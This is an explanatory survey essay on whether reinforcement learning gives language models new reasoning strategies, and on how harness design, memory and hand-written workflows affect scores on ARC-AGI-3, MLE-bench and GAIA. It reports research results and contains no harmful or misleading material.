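Guo and colleagues claim that R1-Zero developed sophisticated strategies by itself, but they also conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the second point much further in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, comparing pass@k scores before and after reinforcement learning for values of k up to the hundreds. If training creates new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead however many attempts the base model gets.

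In these tests, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on a single attempt but did not increase the number of problems the model could solve given many attempts. On one set of competition problems, training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy from 10.2% to 28.3%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the base model solved 69.1% and the trained model 63.9%. On the AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while a trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

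A base model given hundreds of attempts might reach some correct answers by guessing. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. In a set of school-level word problems, the base model had solved 25 questions on which fewer than 5% of its attempts were right. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's reasoning let it solve more problems.

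Researchers including several at NVIDIA disagreed, arguing that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model can't solve even with extensive sampling. Their method, ProRL, continues reinforcement learning for much longer and takes measures to keep the model exploring.

Four of ProRL's authors later helped test its models question by question in *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). Each model had between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the benchmark. One ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the base model had solved. The gains were mostly outside mathematics. However, this base model had already trained on R1's reasoning, so there may have been less left for it to discover.

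Wu and colleagues also point out that "new" needs a careful definition. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so no solution is strictly impossible for it. If a solution appears once in 10,000 attempts, 1,024 attempts would find it only about 10% of the time. A base model's failure to produce a solution in testing is therefore evidence that it produces that solution very rarely, not that it can't.

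The training is still useful. On a hard graph-colouring task, the ProRL model was right 96% of the time on its first attempt and its base model 12%, although both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. A user who can't check answers would much rather have the ProRL model. But pass@k can't show how a model solved a problem, or whether the method was in its pretraining data. The argument was still going in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) appeared with a title that directly contradicts Yue and colleagues.

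### A language with known rules

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built an artificial language with twenty letters and 38 rules. Each rule links a letter to a short string and can be applied in either direction, expanding the letter into the string or contracting the string into the letter. No two rules share a string, so a contraction is never ambiguous.

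The team pretrained a small language model from scratch on long chains of random legal steps, each applying a single rule. The chains led towards no goal and contained no shortcuts. In the second stage, the model had to shrink a long word to one target letter, writing down every step. It earned a reward of 1 if it kept to the format and ended on the right letter, and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on whether the steps were legal, so in principle the model could earn it with illegal ones.

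The model also had only 256 tokens for its solution. A solution made of single steps fits within this limit at difficulty 1, but it is one step too long at difficulty 2, two steps too long at difficulty 3, and so on up to difficulty 5. To solve problems above difficulty 1, the model has to do more in each step. Training covered difficulties 1 to 3.

Because the rules are known, a program can sort every step the model writes into four classes. A primitive step applies one rule. A macro step combines several successive rules. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model can rewrite "bae" as "bc" and then as "a", or go directly from "bae" to "a". A parallel step applies separate rules to different parts of the word. If "dff" contracts to "b" and "ae" to "c", the model can turn "dffae" into "bc" in one step. Any other step is spurious, meaning no combination of rules permits it.

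The pretrained model solved 14 of 80 new problems (17.5%) when given 1,024 attempts at each. Ten of the 14 were at difficulty 1, and it solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

The audit shows that early successes consisted mainly of primitive steps, which the model was learning to use more reliably. Macro steps began to increase around iteration 5,000 of training and overtook primitive steps near iteration 12,500. Parallel steps spread later. The model found new macros fastest around iteration 10,000. By the end, most of the macros it used were ones it had found earlier, so it had built up a stock of methods rather than relying on finding new ones by chance each time.

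This also explains how a model can learn to solve problems that the base model never solves. GRPO can only reinforce what the model writes, and the base model almost never writes a full solution to a level 5 problem. But it may occasionally skip a line on an easier problem and still answer correctly. Training makes that skip more common, and several such skips can bring a level 5 problem within the limit. Abdulsalam and colleagues describe the base model as supplying the ingredients and reinforcement learning as building the procedure.

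How much this counts against Yue and colleagues depends on how one defines an ability. The hard problems use the same rules as the easy ones, and a sufficiently accurate model could solve them with primitive steps if it had more space. Combining steps into reusable units is much of what people mean by getting better at algebra, so it seems a little ungenerous to say that the model only learned to write more compactly. Still, the experiment was designed to make the old method fail, which ordinary mathematics training doesn't usually do.

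### Why the valid shortcuts survived

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained another copy of the pretrained model by rejection fine-tuning. Like reinforcement learning, this method samples attempts at each problem, but it discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the successes. The fine-tuned model improved faster at first, then levelled off, while the model trained by reinforcement learning kept improving. The fine-tuned model tried plenty of shortcuts, but far more of them were spurious than with reinforcement learning.

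The advantage formula explains the difference. Suppose n of G attempts at a problem succeed. Each success then has an advantage of √((G − n)/n), and each failure has an advantage of −√(n/(G − n)). If some feature, such as a particular shortcut, appears in k+ of the successes and k− of the failures, the advantages of the attempts that contain it add up to

√(n(G − n)) × [k+/n − k−/(G − n)].

The bracket is the share of successes that contain the feature minus the share of failures that contain it. The factor in front is positive, so the sign of the bracket determines whether training makes the feature more or less common.

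Suppose a model makes 16 attempts, of which 4 succeed. A valid shortcut appears in 3 of the 4 successes and 2 of the 12 failures. The difference between these rates is 3/4 − 2/12 = +0.58, so reinforcement learning will make the model use the shortcut more. A spurious step appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the failures, a difference of 2/4 − 9/12 = −0.25, so the model will use it less. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the 4 successes. Half of them contain the spurious step, so the model learns to copy it too.

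Spurious steps are presumably more common in failures because an illegal rewrite usually produces a word that no longer shrinks to the right letter. This pattern comes from the task, and the reward doesn't guarantee it. GRPO doesn't identify which step caused a success, so it would reinforce an illegal step that reliably led to the right letter just as it reinforces a valid one. The formula leaves out some parts of the real algorithm. It also gives no signal when all the attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, so the model can't learn directly from a problem that is far too hard for it.

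According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, imitation would push the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning if it had unlimited samples and very small updates. The two differ in practice because imitation trains the model on a small batch of successes, including accidental ones, and then samples the next batch from the updated model.

### The same test on Qwen3-4B

In the artificial language each macro is a fixed string, so the model might just have memorised a list. The team therefore repeated the experiment on Qwen3-4B, a language model about a hundred times larger, using circuits of logic gates. The model had to simplify each circuit within 128 tokens. The team replaced the gates' names with meaningless symbols so that the model couldn't use what it had read about logic, and taught it only how to remove one gate at a time.

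Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit, but it rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After training, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty. A program checked every step of these solutions and found that all were valid and each used at least one macro.

The macros also worked with variables the model had not seen in that combination. One macro turns X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) into X, where ⊕ means "one or the other but not both", because Y ⊕ Y is always false and can be dropped. The trained model applied this macro correctly on all 20 circuits where it used it. It also applied a related rule, X or (Y ⊕ Y) becomes X, on 7 of 9 circuits, although training had never demonstrated or required it. But it failed on all 11 circuits that involved a different kind of rule, (X and Y) or X becomes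 X. The model had learned something more general than a list of strings, though it stayed close to what training had rewarded.

### Choosing among strategies the model already has

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) ran a similarly controlled experiment and saw no new strategies. They used a smaller Qwen model and arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 10 and the digits have scrambled names. The model had to either find the result from a starting number and a list of operations (evaluation) or find the starting number from the result (inversion).

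The team taught the model to solve these problems by working forward through the operations, by working backward from the end, or by either method at random. Forward reasoning suits evaluation and backward reasoning suits inversion. The examples had two to five operations, and reinforcement learning then used problems with six to nine. These are the single-attempt scores on the longer problems:

| Strategies in the examples | All problems, before | All problems, after | Evaluation, after | Inversion, after |
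|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% | 99.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% | 11.6% | 96.0% |
| Both, at random | 47.0% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 94.1% |

The model that started with both strategies learned within about 40 steps to match each problem with the right one. It then got better at carrying them out, which took longer. The models that started with only one strategy improved only on the problems it suited, if at all. Neither learned the other strategy, although it would have earned them far more reward.

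This is a plausible explanation for R1-Zero's use of "wait". When Krishnamurthy and colleagues set the share of evaluation problems in training to 90%, about 90% of the model's solutions came to use forward reasoning. The model was choosing the strategy that suited each problem, but someone who counted only the solutions might have thought that training had made it prefer forward reasoning in general. Reflection could have spread through R1-Zero in the same way, as a habit that the model already had and that suited hard problems.

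The two 2026 studies conflict less than they seem to. A macro merges steps the model can already do, and it can appear by accident when an attempt skips a line. Switching from forward to backward reasoning changes almost every line of a solution, so the model will hardly ever do it by chance. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also set no length limit that ruled out the old methods, and they trained for only 500 to 1,000 steps, whereas the macros took thousands of iterations to spread. Their study leaves open whether longer training on harder problems would produce something new.

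In both studies, the results also depended heavily on the earlier stages of training. In the artificial language, a model developed shortcuts only if its pretraining chains contained several contractions in a row. A similar number of scattered contractions produced few shortcuts. In the arithmetic study, reinforcement learning taught a model to solve chains of three to five linked problems if it had already seen chains of two. Without those examples, the model did not learn to link problems, even though it could solve each one separately.

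People can sometimes supply the reasoning strategies a model lacks. Chen, Li and Niu (2025), in *rSIM*, found that reinforcement learning failed on a model with half a billion parameters that initially showed no reasoning strategies. They wrote nine strategies by hand, such as breaking a problem into parts or checking a result, and added a second small model that chose one at each step. After the two models were trained together, the original model matched one 28 times its size on a standard mathematics test. The system also had to learn when to use the strategies. When an untrained model with 3 billion parameters chose them for a different small model, accuracy fell from 30.6% to 27.4%.

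### Why such an audit is rarely possible in ordinary language

Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step because they had 38 rules and a format that marked where each step began and ended. Ordinary reasoning has neither, since a single sentence in a proof may contain three inferences or none, and nobody can list all the valid inferences. DeepSeek's process reward model failed for much the same reasons. A program that could reliably judge every step of an argument in English would be useful for both training and auditing.

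Researchers therefore use rougher methods. Counting how often a model writes "wait" shows that its style has changed, but not that it rechecked anything. Reading the text gives better evidence but is slow, so Yue and colleagues did it only for a few dozen of the hardest questions. Even a careful reader can't tell whether a valid argument is new to the model or resembles something in the trillions of words of its pretraining data. The reader also can't tell from the text alone whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

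Logic and programming allow an intermediate kind of audit, as the circuit experiment shows. A program can check each line of a solution, even when the model started with knowledge that nobody has catalogued. But the audit covers only what the model writes. It can show that "bae to a" is a valid step and when the model began to use it, but not how the network's weights determine that the step applies.

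## ARC-AGI-3: hand-written strategies, readable notes and hidden memory

In the artificial-language experiment, the model knew the rules and had to find better ways of using them. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, the player must also work out the rules. This makes it a good test of whether a strategy people write in advance helps with a game they have not seen. It is also relevant to interpretability, because models score very differently depending on whether they must keep their memory in notes that outsiders can read.

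The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. According to its *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), human designers made every game, and the player gets no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and on each turn presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a game called ft09. In it, the player must learn by trial and error that small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours should match a reference colour and which should differ, that clicking a tile changes its colour, and that in later levels some controls change several tiles at once.

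The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for a completed level as

(h/a)²,

where a is the number of actions the player took and h is the number that a roughly median person needed, among those who finished the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as that person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. There is a small bonus for beating the person, and later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them.

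At least two of the ten people who tried each ARC-AGI-3 game finished all its levels. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of four leading models at launch.

### Strategies that people wrote for the games

The Foundation had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the games. It then tested these harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen, and the results varied widely. With the Duke harness, one of these, Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but it scored 0% on BP35 with or without the harness. The Foundation considers this clear evidence that success on games a harness's builders know does not carry over to games they don't.

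The evidence is weaker than that. *ARC-AGI-3* names three games as the researchers' targets, and neither TR87 nor BP35 is among them, so it is unclear how familiar TR87 was. BP35 also seems unusually difficult. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later and much better equipped model scored 100% on TR87 but only 8.8% on BP35, so differences between the games probably explain some of the contrast.

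The general worry is still reasonable. To illustrate it, the Foundation released a harness that replays human moves. The harness scores 100% on the public games but would be useless on any others. For official scores, the Foundation therefore uses private games and gives every model the same short prompt and no tools.

Some contestants also found that their own strategies made their systems play worse. ARC Prize runs a competition for open-source systems that must run offline on limited hardware. The first milestone prize, for entries up to the end of June, went to The Duck, by Tufa Labs. The Duck puts a small model, Qwen 3.6 27B, in a live Python session, where it writes code to examine the board, makes a move and looks at the result. Tufa Labs reported that hand-crafted tools hurt the model, which played better when it improvised. The team credited its gains to better base models and to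 letting the model see images of the board.

The third-place entry had tools for proposing several moves and choosing between them, but its author's best run had all of these tools switched off. ARC Prize gives no scores for the versions with the tools on, so it is unclear how much they hurt performance. The second-place entry still uses hand-written rules, which make it favour clicking on small, rare-coloured shapes that look like buttons and stop clicking on a type of object that never responds.

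That rule about buttons is a strategy, because it tells the system how to play. A Python session is a tool and a record of past moves is memory, and with either one the model still decides what to do. People write all three, but the strategy depends much more on a guess about what the games will be like. The distinction is not sharp, because a tool can also depend on such a guess. The Duck also had a tool for zooming in on regions of the board, which helps only if regions matter, and the Foundation counts even the choice of tools as a way of fitting a harness to the benchmark.

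### Retained reasoning and compaction

The official harness supplied no strategy but restricted memory. OpenAI noticed this in July 2026, when its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and had finished Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to two features of the harness.

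Sol reasons privately before each move, and the harness discarded this reasoning afterwards. On the next turn, the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part, so in a long game Sol lost its early observations too. A board has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit allowed about forty boards.

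OpenAI changed both features. Retained reasoning keeps the private reasoning in the conversation so the model can use it on later turns. Compaction replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary, instead of cutting off the beginning. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

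Neither setting gives the model any information about how to play. OpenAI trains its models with both and uses both in ChatGPT. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet made a similar distinction in his reply, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepted general-purpose settings available to every user of a company's API.

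### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize now reports results under two conditions. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. For OpenAI, these are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores from September 2026. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it replies.

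| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores in their columns. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

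Many reports compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses. Under the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, so most of the headline improvement would have appeared without hidden memory.

Effort makes a large difference to scores under the Standard harness but hardly any with the adapter. This makes sense if a model without its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct the game on every turn, and so needs to think hard each time. Oddly, Astra scored twice as high under the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low effort. ARC Prize does not explain this. A model with its private reasoning switched off may do its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. But ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* specifies a single run for each score, so the difference could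 also be partly chance.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 70.3% with the Standard harness and 100% with the adapter. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 49.8% and 97.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, 81.2%, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% as its best overall. The leading models score within three points of each other when they can use their developers' memory features, but differ by more than thirty points when they can't. The differences in Standard scores are now probably due largely to how well the models write notes to themselves.

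### What a person can follow in Astra's notes

Some of Astra's notes are in a shorthand it made up while playing. In s5i5, a game with mechanisms that the player can lengthen, shorten and rotate, one note begins `L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…`. This gives the level, a rotation and the length of the mechanism with colour number 14. A plan in the same game reads `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`. Another note, `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)`, lists the controls and where to click for each. In the game wa30, Astra wrote `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, meaning the player is at that position and carrying nothing.

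A patient reader can follow most of this, especially with the replays that ARC Prize publishes. For instance, the reader can check the second list by seeing whether clicking at (49,18) rotates something. A label like "q2" is harder to understand because Astra never had to define it for anyone else. ARC Prize interprets it as a local rotation index, which fits.

The notes record Astra's conclusions much better than how it reached them. They contain rules, positions and unfinished plans, but a finished rule doesn't show which experiments led to it or which other rules Astra considered. When a model fails, that history can be the most useful part. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays together with the models' reasoning to find out how two models that scored under 1% had gone wrong.

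Astra's programs are easier to check than its shorthand. ARC Prize also tried the model in PRO-LONG, a harness that keeps a complete history of the game and lets the model search it with code. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra started with `maze_solver.py` to find its way around. It added `combat_solver.py` when it met the combat rules and `patrol_solver.py` to predict the patrols, and it used `sync_state.py` to compare its predictions with the real board. Anyone who knows Python can read or run these files, and a mistaken rule will eventually produce a wrong prediction. PRO-LONG supplied the memory and the means to run code, but Astra itself separated combat from patrols.

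Gary Marcus, who has long advocated AI systems that build explicit symbolic models of the world, was pleased to see Astra build one. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he also writes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is, and that the company has disclosed little about how the system works. A learned procedure produces the notes and solvers. Reading them helps people predict Astra's next moves in s5i5, but not when it will fail to build a good model of another game.

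### Why the gap is not the price of readability

Astra scored 37 points lower under the Standard harness than with the adapter, but readable memory may not be the reason. The adapter does make it harder for outsiders to see what Astra carries between turns. Under the Standard harness, the model reasons privately within a turn, but outsiders can see everything that passes to the next one. With the adapter, some of what passes is what ARC Prize calls "opaque reasoning state", which even its own testers cannot see. If Astra acts on a mistaken belief from fifty moves earlier, that belief may not appear in any record the testers have.

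But the adapter changes two settings at once. Dropping old boards from the record lowers a model's score even if all its reasoning is public, so part of the gain may come from better handling of material that was never hidden. OpenAI reports a single score for Sol with both changes, and ARC Prize does the same for Astra. The gap also depends on the effort setting, ranging from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort.

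When reasoning is retained, the model remembers more and outsiders see less of what it remembers. The extra memory is probably what raises the score, and a model would presumably play just as well if OpenAI kept all its reasoning and also published it. One could test this with an open-weight model by comparing its performance when its full reasoning is retained in plain view with its performance when it keeps only short notes. OpenAI's models are also trained with their past reasoning available, so the Standard harness is unfamiliar to them. A model that had practised writing complete notes might lose much less of its score under that harness.

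The scores are therefore much better evidence about the cost of forgetting than about the cost of being readable. (Whether the hidden reasoning would be an accurate account of the model's procedure, if people could read it, is a separate problem.)

Other systems have done well with memory that people can inspect. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. Its agents test guesses about a game with short runs of moves, then write confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files. Astra's published shorthand doesn't include rejected hypotheses. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices together, so the score doesn't show how much the files contributed.

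### Theories of a game written as programs

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests readable memory more directly. Its harness requires the model to write its understanding of a game as a program that takes the current board and an action and predicts the next board. The harness then replays every move so far through the program and lists the wrong predictions so that the model can revise the program. Once the program is good enough, the model can use it to search for a series of moves that reaches a goal, which uses no actions in the real game. When the model plays the series, the harness checks each result and cancels the remaining moves if a result differs from the program's prediction.

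With Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2% on the 25 public games. The same model scored 58.7% in Claude Code, an ordinary coding harness in which it could keep notes and run programs. Schema raised two other models' scores by similar amounts.

People chose Schema's strategy, in which the model forms a theory, tests it, plans with it and stops when it fails. Unlike the rule about buttons, this strategy is for learning a game and assumes very little about what the game contains. That may be why it also helped on a separate set of text-based games.

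Zeng and colleagues removed the parts one at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games. The full harness scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with prose notes reduced this to 58.8%. Without the check against past moves the score was 62.3%, and without the search it was 59.2%. Removing the simplest rule, which stops a plan when a prediction fails, caused the largest drop, to 52.4%. In one level of a run without that rule, the model treated refuelling stations as reusable. It continued for 42 moves after the first wrong prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

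The more readable and testable form of memory was also the more accurate one here. In one level, the version with prose notes kept revisiting the rules for connecting pieces and took 1,219 actions, while the version with a program took 279. Prose is easier for most people to read, but it is harder to check a paragraph than a program against something that happened 200 moves ago. The program only partly explains the model's behavior, because it doesn't show how the model chooses what to investigate or which plan to follow.

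A program can also pass the check and still be wrong about an object the player has not touched, as with the refuelling stations before the first return visit. The games were public, so some models may have been trained on them. It is hard to guess how the 99.2% would translate to the private games, because the Foundation described those as harder in its paper and as easier in its later testing policy.

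In Schema, a neural network writes the programs, and doing without one lowers accuracy considerably. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a solver with no neural network and entirely readable reasoning. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark with fixed grids instead of games, where GPT-6.2 Astra's official score is 95.8%. The readable solver cost a small fraction of a cent per puzzle.

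### Models that write their own harness

People designed Schema, but a model can also write parts of its own harness. Wang and colleagues let models do this during each game. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3% in a visual harness with its memory features switched off, 59.3% when it could keep and revise a memory, and 77.5% when it could also write its own tools and instructions. For GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, the scores were 21.1%, 25.9% and 38.2%. Memory alone helped Terra only a little, and the tools it wrote, such as one that compares successive boards, helped more. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, revising the harness was no better than making several attempts.

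A harness that a model fits to one game may not help with another. Lehmann and Vahdati tested this by having models write a reusable harness, test it on five games and revise it twice. They then ran every version on twenty other games. Across 27 harnesses, the two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the five games and by 2.80 on the other twenty. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average benefit on those twenty games could be zero. The Foundation had worried that people would fit harnesses to the games they knew, and models appear to do the same.

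The models also changed the code too often. They could have kept the existing version at any point, but all 54 revisions altered it. Choosing whichever version did best on the five games would have raised the average gain on the others from 2.80 to 4.53 points, though Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule only after seeing the results.

Memory was again important in some of the largest changes. One GPT-5.6 Sol harness rose from 29.24% to 53.56% after a revision that improved its use of memory, its handling of observations and its action budget. In another, Sol replaced a chain of linked responses with independent calls and a small fixed memory. This cut the cost per game from $31.39 to $7.18, but the score also fell from 43.95% to 21.99%. The change had reintroduced something like the forgetting that OpenAI found in the official harness.

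Harnesses that people steered did much better with the same models. With Claude Opus 5, one of them, Tycho, reached 100% on every public game, while the harnesses the model wrote itself averaged 39.95% on the twenty test games. Tycho keeps a complete record of play and probably calls the model many more times per game, so human ingenuity is only one possible reason for the higher score. GPT-6 Astra needed less help, as the harnesses it wrote for itself scored between 92.6% and 97.6%. That is close to the 99.9% it had reached on the private games with a harness that did little more than preserve its reasoning.

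## Machine-learning engineering and medical diagnosis: fixed workflows around capable models

On ARC-AGI-3, much of the improvement from harnesses came from memory and the ability to run code. A fixed workflow should help more on longer tasks, since it can divide a day's work into stages, keep several attempts going and abandon a bad idea before it wastes hours. Researchers have compared such workflows with capable models that organise the work themselves.

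### A day of machine-learning engineering

Machine-learning engineering means building a model that predicts something from data, such as which disease a plant has from a photograph. An engineer inspects the data, writes a training program, checks the model's score and tries to improve it. A single trial can take hours. The benchmark MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete at such tasks. Researchers can use it to work out whether an AI system's entry would have won a medal.

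Developers built elaborate harnesses for machine-learning engineering because early language models could only return text. An outer program had to run the code, pass back the error messages and decide what to try next. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested how much of the harness still helps a model that can run code itself. They varied the harness and kept the model, the hardware and the 24-hour time limit the same.

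The plain baseline, Malena, is one long session in which the model reads and writes files and runs commands, with no prescribed plan for using the day. It has a few tools for registering submissions, running jobs in the background and checking the time left. If the model stops early, the harness reports how much time remains.

The largest gain in the study came from letting the model work in such an environment at all, instead of returning a program as text. The team then tried four ways of organising a series of shorter sessions, each lasting up to six hours. One always revised the latest program, another always revised the best, and a third started afresh every time. The fourth, UCB1, is a classic rule for balancing promising options against neglected ones. It revises the program with the highest value of

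(rank of the best result it has led to, scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.75 × √(ln(T + 1)/(C + 1)),

where T is the number of programs so far and C is the number of direct revisions of this one. With ten programs in the tree, a program with no revisions gets a bonus of 1.16 and one with three revisions gets 0.58, so the rule often returns to neglected ideas.

The choice of rule made no statistically significant difference. With GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, Malena won medals more often than all four, by 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points. The comparison also reflects session length, because each shorter session could complete only one full training run. Malena could also reuse its data-loading code and its validation method, which estimates a program's score on unseen data. In sessions that started afresh, the model designed a new validation method each time, so scores were hard to compare across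 sessions and the harness often submitted the wrong program.

Adding workers didn't help either. On 14 of the harder competitions, Malena won medals in 55.7% of runs. The rate was 45.2% when the harness encouraged Malena to delegate to subagents, and 52.4% when three copies worked in parallel. Neither difference was statistically significant. When the three copies could also send each other messages, the rate was clearly lower, at 33.3%.

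### Four published harnesses

The team also ran four harnesses that other researchers had built for this kind of work. MLEvolve searches a tree of programs. Arbor has a coordinator that keeps a tree of ideas and executors that test them. AiScientist gives one agent a set of research operations and two running logs, and ScienceFlow runs exploratory workers under a written plan. These are the shares of runs that won a medal on 30 competitions:

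| Model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | – |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | – | 20.0% | 22.2% | – |

With GLM 5.2, every added structure did worse than the plain session. With Kimi K3, Arbor won as many medals as the plain session but ranked lower against the human entries on average. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor's lead was small enough to be chance. Only Gemma 4 31B, the weakest model, clearly benefited from a fixed workflow. With MLEvolve, it beat 42.9% of human entries on average, compared with 32.4% in the plain session, although the difference in medals was not significant.

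So hand-written search seems to help models that can't yet manage a long search well and hinder those that can. But this evidence comes from only four models, and Gemma also had a shorter context window (the amount of text it can process at once), which may have hurt its performance in a day-long session.

The scores also don't always mean that MLEvolve's search was bad. With Kimi K3, it produced a medal-winning program in 63.3% of runs, almost as often as Malena (65.6%), but submitted one in only 50.0%. Like o1-ioi, it was better at finding good programs than at choosing which to submit.

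A more serious worry is that Brilliantov and colleagues built Malena themselves. They did fix bugs in the rival harnesses and try alternative settings, one of which made a large difference. On ten competitions, MLEvolve with DeepSeek V4 Flash had a medal rate of 0% at maximum reasoning effort and 25% at medium effort. Shorter reasoning let it complete about 63 search steps in a day instead of 19. The team used medium effort for that model's results but kept the maximum for the other models. They consider the problem specific to DeepSeek, but running the same test with GLM 5.2 would help check this.

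With GLM 5.2, the plain session cost about $12 per run in model fees, compared with $2 for AiScientist, because the plain session sends its growing conversation back to the model at every turn. The difference matters less once GPU rental is included, which costs $24 to $85 a day.

Malena also relies on some human design. Without its clock and its background-job tools, its medal rate with GLM 5.2 fell from 59.4% to 50.6%. Removing the job tools alone did not lower the rate, so the drop apparently came from losing the clock. The team also wrote eight guides to common strategies, including one on when to give up on an approach, but these gave no significant improvement, apparently because the model had already learned the strategies.

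### General questions and software repairs

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports less clear-cut results from a controlled comparison that tested three harnesses with five models. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and several steps. The first harness, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The second gives the same model three roles: a planner proposes steps, an actor carries them out, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back. In the third, the model writes one plan without using tools and then executes it.

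These are the scores on the harder of the two levels tested, leaving out attempts that ended in a technical error:

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor, rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5% | 52.9% | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 75.5% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.0% | 84.9% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

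Opus, the strongest Claude model in the test, scored about 29 points higher with the three roles than with ReAct. The gain falls to 14 points if technical errors count as wrong answers, which is still large and runs against Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness.

But ReAct also had different tools, with a web browser in place of web search and no text editor, so some of the gain may not come from roles. The two planning harnesses had identical tools. Haiku scored 27 points higher with a rater than without one, Sonnet and Opus changed very little, and Gemini scored 11 points lower. A workflow that suits one model can therefore hurt another, even when both are fairly strong.

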